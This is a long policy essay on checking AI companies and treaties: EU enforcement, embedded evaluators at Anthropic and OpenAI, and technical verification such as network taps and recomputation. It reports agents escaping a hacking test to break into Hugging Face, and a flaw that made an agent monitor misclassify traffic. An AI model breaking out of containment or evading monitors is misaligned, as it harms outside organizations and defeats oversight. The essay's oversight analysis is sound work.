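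The argument is weaker for incidents that cross borders, because another government may discover the damage anyway and mistake it for an attack. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later governments adopted a convention on early notification, which the Soviet Union joined. It requires a warning when a release of radioactivity could significantly affect another country, but lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI would cover an agent that had reached foreign networks, but not a military system that failed at home.

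## 2024 to 2026: what AI companies open to outsiders and what they withhold

AI companies have been more willing than governments to let outsiders check their work, though mostly on terms the companies helped to write. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model there, such as the model behind a chatbot, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including against American companies, since August 2, 2026.

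### What European law can demand

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. It must say what it wants, why and by when, and it can fine a company that gives false or incomplete answers. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the company is complying, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's API, the interface customers' programs use to send questions to the model, or by other technical means, including the source code.

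A company that breaks the rules can lose access to the European market. It can also be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

The Act also requires officials to request only the data they strictly need, keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and delete the data once they no longer need it. West Germany and Japan obtained similar commitments from nuclear inspectors in 1971. The provisions on evaluating models do not mention visits to offices or data centers, so an official could test a model thoroughly and still not see how the company's own staff use it.

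This gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argued that the Act does not cover such testing.

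Their argument rests on an exemption for research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Read literally, the exemption covers an agent that escapes from a test of an unreleased model. The Commission can reply that the Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so these duties would apply well before release. This reply is stronger for a model the company later sells than for one it only ever uses itself, which is also the kind outsiders know least about.

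The dispute may soon be tested in formal investigations. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open them into both companies as early as that month.

### A lawsuit over training data

Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, rather than show the information to officials. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material.

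Elon Musk's company xAI sued just before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of data was a trade secret, that the law took this property without compensation, and that it forced the company to speak. The trade-secret objection had some force in principle, because a chemical inspector who sees a recipe must keep it secret, while competitors can read anything on a public web page. Publication also allows nothing like managed access, in which a site can shroud equipment and keep some doors closed to inspectors.

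How much a summary reveals depends on its detail. A rival would learn almost nothing from a statement that a company used trillions of words from public websites, but could gain a lot from the name of an obscure archive that made a model unusually good at chemistry. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that the law would expose any. The ruling put xAI in an awkward position, because a company that wants a court to protect a secret has to explain, at least to the judge, what the secret is.

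### The pledges of September 2026

Pressure for deeper access came partly from inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for tools to control the pace of AI development. Companies that agreed to slow down together would also need some way to check that the others were doing so.

In 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with the same access to its internal systems as employees. Until then outside testers had mostly sent questions through an API to a nearly finished model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

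*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial of the idea. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which made it much less likely to check what they were doing. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester with only API access could not have found it.

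In the second trial, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access", whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a matching pledge on September 12. Charnock and colleagues report that Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, expressed general support.

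Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is a much weaker promise than employee-like access, since a company could keep it by hiring an auditor to read a few documents. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes a little further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law, but it does not require that the auditor work on site.

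### Who could stop publication

The agreements before October gave companies considerable control over what evaluators could publish. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

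Anthropic's formal terms were similar. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that the company could veto their review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. Even an unused veto has some effect, because evaluators know about it while they write. The reviewers agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new ones.

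Anthropic announced the new arrangement on October 15. Six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops and office space, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Anthropic's terms. OpenAI announced four pilots on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's partners were METR, Apollo Research, and two American organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyzes their internal workings.

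| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four partners |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training records, tests and monitoring data, chosen for each partner |
| For how long | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks. METR: a first phase on one training run |
| Who sets the questions | METR makes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Each partner has an agreed subject; METR sets priorities within its one run |
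| What the company may remove from reports | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Transluce also may not publish results on internal-only models |
| What employees may say | Anthropic encourages them to share what they would share with colleagues working on the same risks | Apollo Research may talk to approved employees, and needs more than their word to publish what they say |
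| What happens in a dispute | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce may appeal to executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI's partners have different jobs. Apollo Research is sending six people to investigate whether training rewards models for working against their developers. They will also study whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether OpenAI would notice it. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring too. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings.

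*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This right is useful because a company that refuses a reasonable request will have to explain itself.

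Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Employees at AI companies often work with a model long before customers do, so this rule hides the newest systems, which outsiders cannot test. The board's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings. This lets someone above management act on them, but it does not help the public judge whether the committee acted well.

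### An engineer's remark

The most unusual clause in OpenAI's terms restricts the use of what employees say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation that it cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo Research evaluator over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. The evaluator can look for a two-week gap in the records OpenAI provided. If those records do not cover the system, the evaluator can ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI may decline, and Apollo Research can then report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

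Such a rule makes some sense, since the engineer might be wrong or have misunderstood the question. But it lets the company decide whether to confirm a fact that may embarrass it. A request to confirm something that only three people knew would also help the company identify who had talked.

Another rule applies when an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An approved list can protect the people on it from later accusations of speaking without permission. But it exposes an unlisted employee who has a complaint about management, because management will hear of the conversation before it happens.

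### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

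Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the program and praised its choice of evaluators, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the program as carrying out the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He thought the terms plausibly satisfied the accord, but took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

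OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and had a process for getting official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

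The critics are right about the pledge. The clearest evidence comes from Transluce, one of OpenAI's own partners, which writes that its access "is not comparable" to employee-like access. Apollo Research had argued in September that meaningful testing required employee-equivalent access, but seven weeks later it accepted something narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the deal.

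OpenAI's reasons explain a cautious start better than they explain the pledge, because there were no standards in September either. But its program is only a few weeks old, and OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment early in 2027. It would be much harder to defend using the same terms for that second round.

Charnock and colleagues had suggested a standard in September, before either company announced its terms. They wrote that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a company should give reasons for refusing a request and have only a narrow right to redact. They also wanted evaluators to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Anthropic's October terms come close to this standard on access and redaction. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are further from it, although OpenAI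 does provide a route of appeal to the board committee, which the paper recommends.

OpenAI had set out its own principles that month. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give companies time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them and let companies ask for redactions. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a flaw in the company's security that hackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model was trained badly, which nobody outside could exploit.

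### Three dismissals

On October 9, after the pledge and before the pilots, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month.

The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

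The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can tell an evaluator something important about safety and still break a rule about how to share it. The public accounts do not show what information was involved or whether OpenAI had enforced the same rule against anyone else, which are the facts that would most help settle who is right. No public evidence shows that the case led to the approved lists in the November terms.

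Whoever is right, other employees now know that contact with an evaluator was at issue in a dismissal. Some will say less as a result, including people on the approved list. Anthropic's encouragement to share information openly has the same weakness, because it doesn't guarantee that employees won't be fired for doing so. Weapons inspectors faced a far more dangerous version of this problem when they interviewed scientists whose government was listening.

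### What Anthropic removed

METR published its most detailed findings about Anthropic on November 5. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR interviewed researchers and received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

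METR's team considered how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. An improvement that used to take 12 months would now take about six, or anywhere from four to nine. A six-week review followed by months of negotiation over the text could therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

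The access let METR check a public statement against private evidence. In August Anthropic had publicly described the speedup as significant but less than twofold. METR could also read a confidential version of the report, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was probably too high but did not rule out that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

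In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A company that alone decides whether it has crossed such a threshold has an obvious incentive to decide that it hasn't.

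METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, describe which evidence was missing and say where the omissions mattered. But METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

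Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The explanation is believable, because any competitor would like to know which methods had doubled Anthropic's pace. It is also convenient, because the same redactions keep critics from questioning Anthropic's account of the risk. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion less reassuring than its own.

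Earlier redactions had withheld much less useful information from the public. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five that Anthropic had made in another risk report, four of them labeled as protecting intellectual property. One of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, but METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have hurt Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Redactions matter more when the subject is how fast a company is progressing, because the best evidence of its speed is the methods it is using. An inspector, by contrast, can establish that a chemical plant makes no sarin without publishing the recipe for its pesticide.

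Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra reasons that scientists have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict is worth little without the evidence behind it. If the evidence is public, outside scientists can form their own views and notice when a company has hired a friendly evaluator.

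Cotra also wants competitors to learn from these reports, because companies seldom share safety methods privately. This worries Anthropic, because a technique for monitoring thousands of AI agents could help a rival run more agents as well as run them more safely. Companies could reasonably publish far more about their safeguards while keeping training methods secret, but public reports on the speed of research will remain hard to write.

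### Leaks through the evaluators

Evaluators can leak secrets without meaning to. In 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later methodically probed its publicly accessible systems. An API key works like a password, and this one gave access only to models that were already public. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information, but the incidents show that somebody thinks evaluators are worth attacking. An organization that holds confidential material from several AI companies would be an even better target, much as the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague is for hackers.

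Embedded evaluators can work on a company laptop in a company office, which reduces this risk because the material doesn't have to pass over their own network. But working in the building also increases the risk, because they overhear conversations and see screens that have nothing to do with their task.

Charnock and colleagues recommend limiting evaluators to the systems they need, logging what they do and checking anything they take out. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they have supervised. An AI company's own engineers may be able to move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under these rules could pose less risk to trade secrets than they do. The chemical industry's experience supports this, since employees were involved in many of the thefts it reported.

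Another reason for companies to be careful, which they mention less often, is that whatever an evaluator writes down may end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over a report that its own security consultant had prepared. A company that invites evaluators in and learns of a serious flaw may therefore be creating evidence against itself, while a competitor that never looked has nothing to hand over. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could discourage voluntary assessments. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the company of a court order, and the company can then ask the judge to keep the material confidential.

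### Evaluators a company chooses

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the government can punish it for refusing them a document. METR has access only with Anthropic's consent, and both AI companies entered these agreements voluntarily and could let them lapse. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, even if, like Transluce, it takes no fee.

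A regulator would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The European Commission can compel a company to answer and fine it for lying, and it does not depend on the company's continued goodwill. But a company that faces a fine will have its lawyers answer, and its engineers are unlikely to volunteer that a monitor was off. METR found the flawed setting at Anthropic because it was working with people who wanted to know about it. Charnock and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having evaluators take serious, unresolved concerns to a government body. This would give the evaluators' findings more force, but would probably make some companies more guarded with evaluators.

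Companies would have less protection against inspectors from a rival state than they have against private evaluators. A company can sue an evaluator that breaks a nondisclosure agreement, and can make the evaluator's staff wait before they join a competitor. Neither remedy would do much against a foreign official who takes what he has learned home to a government that wants its own companies to catch up. The US government already accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models. The willingness of Anthropic and OpenAI to host METR's staff is therefore weak evidence that they would accept Chinese inspectors, or that Chinese companies would accept American ones.

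These arrangements would not satisfy China either. A Chinese official reading METR's November report would learn that a Berkeley nonprofit invited by Anthropic thought the risk was low, based on evidence that Anthropic had mostly removed. China would want to send inspectors it had chosen itself.

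## 2020 to 2026: proposals for checking AI without revealing code or weights

A government would have less reason to refuse a rival's inspectors if they could learn only whether it was keeping an agreement. Engineers have been working toward this since 2020. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the field began that year with a paper from researchers at OpenAI, Google Research and several universities, who wanted to use established methods from computer security and cryptography to check promises about AI. Amodo Design is a hardware engineering firm that now builds and tests some of the equipment for these checks.

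In most of the proposals, a company or government declares what its chips have been doing, and the other side checks the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that the declared work follows the rules from checking that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work. The new methods are much better at the first task than at the second.

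### The data center

To enforce a limit on training, a treaty body would need to know how many AI chips a site holds and roughly what they are doing. An inspector who walked through the site and read its list of computing jobs would also learn who uses it and how its owner guards it.

Counting chips is the simplest method. Inspectors count them once, install cameras, and come back to check that none have left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this possible immediately, provided the host lets the inspectors in. The count then gives the verifier a budget of computing time:

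Unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours accounted for

Suppose a site has 20,000 chips, or 14.4 million chip-hours over 30 days, and the owner can account for 14.1 million of them. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second and spends 40 percent of its time on useful work, the missing 300,000 chip-hours are enough for about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. That is less than half a percent of the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations above which Biden's order required a report. The verifier can therefore leave those hours unexplained, which lets the owner keep some of its work entirely private.

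Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their chip-hours by purpose and publish the totals. They think a company could cheat the basic version, but that extra audits could hold the error to about 6 percent. The same percentage is more dangerous at a larger company because it covers more chips. A company with a million chips that could misreport 6 percent of their time could hide the work of 60,000 chips. Those chips could do almost 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 90 days, enough for a very large training run.

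Power readings can show what chips are doing without anyone looking at code. A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs a finished model to answer questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current inside. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator alternated forbidden training with permitted work, the statistical model detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

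This result is better than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested, since that paper judged power readings difficult to use against a determined state. But the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could react only when thousands of chips set off alarms together, as they would during a large training run.

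The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording "permitted" work, the monitor treats training as normal and raises no alarm about later training runs. Someone the verifier trusts would therefore have to know what the chips were doing during the recording, which might require a brief look at the code. The readings also show when a company starts a training run and how busy its site is. Keeping the readings in the building and sending out only the alarms would reduce this leak.

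Another method slows communication between groups of chips to keep them from training a large model together. Inspectors could make sure that each group of, say, 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside. Text passes easily through a slow connection, but chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, a single update would take almost 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The method only suits sites whose owners have promised not to train large models there. Researchers also keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works today could be too loose in a few years.

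*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends finding chips in undeclared data centers by tracking them from the few factories that make them, because this is more reliable than searching for hidden buildings. Chips that left the factory before tracking began would be harder to find.

### The training code

A treaty might forbid certain training methods or limit the computing power used to train a model. The verifier would then need to know which code and data produced the model. An inspector who read the code would learn the company's methods, and the most valuable idea, such as a better order for the training data, might be simple enough to remember. Managed access would be little help because the code the company wants to cover up is also the evidence the inspector needs.

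A cryptographic commitment lets a company keep its code secret now and prove later that the code has not changed. The company runs the code through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or construct a second file that matches. If the company hands over a fingerprint in January and produces a matching file in June, the verifier knows the file has not changed since January.

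Ordinary checksums, which computers use to catch accidental errors, are too weak for this. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* shows how adding a few carefully chosen characters to two records, one of a transfer of 1,000 to Alice and one of a transfer of 9,000, can give them the same checksum. Even a strong fingerprint can reveal which file it came from if there are few possibilities. A verifier who suspected that a company was using one of 50 known programs could fingerprint all 50 and look for a match. The company can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it, and keeping that number secret until it opens the file for inspection.

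A commitment stops a company from changing its declaration later, but doesn't show that the declaration was true. Recomputation tests this by rerunning a sample of the declared work. The company divides its training run into segments and saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each. It gives the verifier fingerprints of the checkpoints, the code and the data. The verifier then picks some segments at random, and for each one the company brings the starting checkpoint, the code and the data into a secure facility that both sides trust. Computers there rerun the segment and compare the result with the next checkpoint, other software looks for forbidden code or data, and only the verdict leaves the facility.

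If a company logs a run in 10,000 segments, 100 of them break the rules, and the verifier recomputes 300, the formula for test ban inspections gives the verifier about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. The check uses about 3 percent as much computation as the run. If the run took 100 days, each segment would cover about 14 minutes, and the 100 bad ones would total one day of forbidden work. Three or seven inspections a year at the sites of Soviet earthquakes gave lower odds, mainly because sending a team to Siberia costs far more than repeating a computation.

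The example assumes that the segments are equal in size, that the company fixes its log before the verifier chooses, and that the facility always recognizes a violation. If the facility recognizes only half of violations, the chance of catching the company falls to 78 percent. Smaller violations are also much harder to catch. With ten bad segments instead of 100, recomputing 300 segments would find a bad one only about 26 percent of the time, and the verifier would have to recompute about 2,600 to restore the 95 percent chance.

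The example's most important assumption is that the log is complete. If the company does the forbidden work on other chips and never logs it, the verifier could recompute all 10,000 segments and find no violation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that using unmonitored computing power is a way around almost any limit on AI research.

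An honest company could also fail the test because of rounding. If a computer that keeps only seven digits adds 0.4 to 1,000,000 and then adds 0.4 again, it rounds down both times and ends with 1,000,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it ends with 1,000,001. AI chips perform enormous numbers of additions in parallel, and their order can vary from one run to the next. Companies can use software that fixes the order, but this slows the computation or takes extra work. Otherwise the verifier has to accept small differences, and a cheater may be able to hide something in them.

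### Recording the traffic

Network taps are the main proposal for catching work that a company leaves out of its log. Chips that train a large model together send each other data through optical fibers. A splitter diverts some of the light to a device that fingerprints each packet (a small bundle of data). The verifier receives only the fingerprints. The company must later show, inside the secure facility, that the declared work would have produced the same traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* stresses that engineers can add taps to existing data centers, whereas security features inside chips must be built in from the start.

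Amodo Design tested whether a device could fingerprint traffic fast enough to keep up with a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. Two fingerprinting methods kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, which Amodo Design considers realistic, but none could handle the smallest packets, which could arrive at 595 million a second. The verifier might therefore have to ban very small packets to prevent a cheater from using them to overwhelm the device. The tests used artificial traffic, and the design needs about one server per link. In 2026, data centers began installing links that carry 1,600 gigabits a second, which Amodo Design still finds difficult to handle.

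Storing the fingerprints is also a burden. With 1,500-byte packets and 16-byte fingerprints, a single busy link would produce about 45 terabytes of fingerprints a day, though that is only about 1 percent of the traffic.

A tap also misses anything that never crosses the wire. A rack of chips could work on a forbidden model, keep the results in memory and send them out later among permitted data. To prevent this, the verifier could periodically make the company fill the memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate. It would then ask for the numbers stored at random places, allowing too little time to recalculate them. A machine that always replies in time must have the numbers in its memory, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

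Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from tests on smaller systems, that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or about 24 hours if the tray also contains disks. A weekly wipe would take up less than half a percent of the owner's computing time without disks and a seventh of it with them. Moving the disks out of the trays would shorten the wipe, but the verifier would then need another way to check the disks.

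A cheater might still encode results in the timing of permitted packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes such signals. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. A version that could withstand attacks by a state's intelligence service would presumably cost far more.

With commitments, taps and recomputation in place, a foreign government would not see the code, but it would learn when each run began, how long it lasted and how much data the chips exchanged. A failed check could expose much more, because the company might have to show what happened in that segment of the run to prove that a broken chip caused the failure.

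### The weights

A government that agreed to use only models that had passed certain tests would have to show that it was not running any others. It could do this by giving inspectors a copy of the weights, but they would then have the model.

The company can commit to a fingerprint here too. The testers fingerprint the weights they test, and someone later checks that the weights on the working servers match. The fingerprint should also cover the software and instructions around the model, since the same weights can behave very differently with different tools. But a server could report the right fingerprint while running other weights, so the verifier needs a way to check the server too.

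One proposal is to have chips report how they are used. When a chip starts, a protected part of it computes a fingerprint of the software and weights that the operator has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this, called Confidential Computing. Such a chip could also run a test in a sealed area that hides the weights from the inspectors and the questions from the company.

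*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-funded state. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false reports. China would also have to trust the manufacturer, and it has already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its H20 chips. Beijing would have to rely on an American company both to certify that American companies were complying and to protect Chinese weights.

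A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence on the chip. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular answer came from the weights behind a particular fingerprint, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the best such systems at thousands of times slower than running the model normally, which made them too slow to use for large models.

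Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a faster prototype, FlashProve, in November, and suggested that such proofs could help check whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace of development. Producing the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). That is far too much to prove every answer, but if the verifier chose one answer in 1,000 after the company had committed to all of them, the proofs would add only 7 to 10 percent to the computing needed. FlashProve covers only the running of a finished model, not its training.

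Even with a perfect proof of this kind, the test results themselves give a rival intelligence. If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, the rival learns how strong its owner's cyber forces may be. Inspectors who saw the model's full answers could also use them to train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation, so the sealed area should release only a score.

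### From surveys to pilots

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of checks. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but expected that cheaters could get around the technical methods until engineers made substantial progress. The table gives their assessment, with two of the kinds sharing a row.

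| Method | Main attraction | Main difficulty in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The closest view of what chips are doing | Untrusted suppliers; owners might have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Engineers can add some versions to existing chips | Proving that the traffic came only from the declared work |
| Sensors with recomputation | Engineers can add them to existing chips | Code and data designed to fool a partial rerun |
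| Whistleblowers and interviews | Simple, with precedents | Loyal or well-rehearsed employees |
| National intelligence | May not need the other side's consent | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also estimated that most technical methods needed years of research. Its outlook for an agreement was more optimistic, because governments could often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered such access.

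In 2026, pilot projects began to fill some of the gaps. Amodo Design is building a trial system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its published results cover only parts of the system, such as fingerprinting and memory wipes.

The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed with H100 chips in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures. This is sensible because a firm that hopes to sell verification equipment has a reason to prefer easy tests. But both pilots involve only a few racks of older chips, and a real agreement would have to cover sites with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

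Interest has grown quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met for a day in May to discuss these methods. The tools are still not ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reasons in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. Checking that a building was drawing almost no power would be easy and would reveal very little. But the owners would lose the use of machines worth billions of dollars, including for work that nobody objected to. On this view, better tools would reduce that loss by letting the data centers run again.

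### Better detection and better spying

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) takes the optimistic view that companies can work under limits that outsiders can verify and audit. If a check revealed only whether a company was complying, the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model would disappear.

Daley also sees a drawback, because whatever makes cheating easier to detect also makes spying easier. If a Chinese data center reported only its total chip-hours each day, a human analyst would learn little from the numbers. But an AI system that compared them with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific papers and chip shipments might work out when the next model would be ready and how often the hardware failed. The Americans could also store the numbers and analyze them again in five years with a better system, so the Chinese government would have to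 consider what the data might reveal in the future as well as now.

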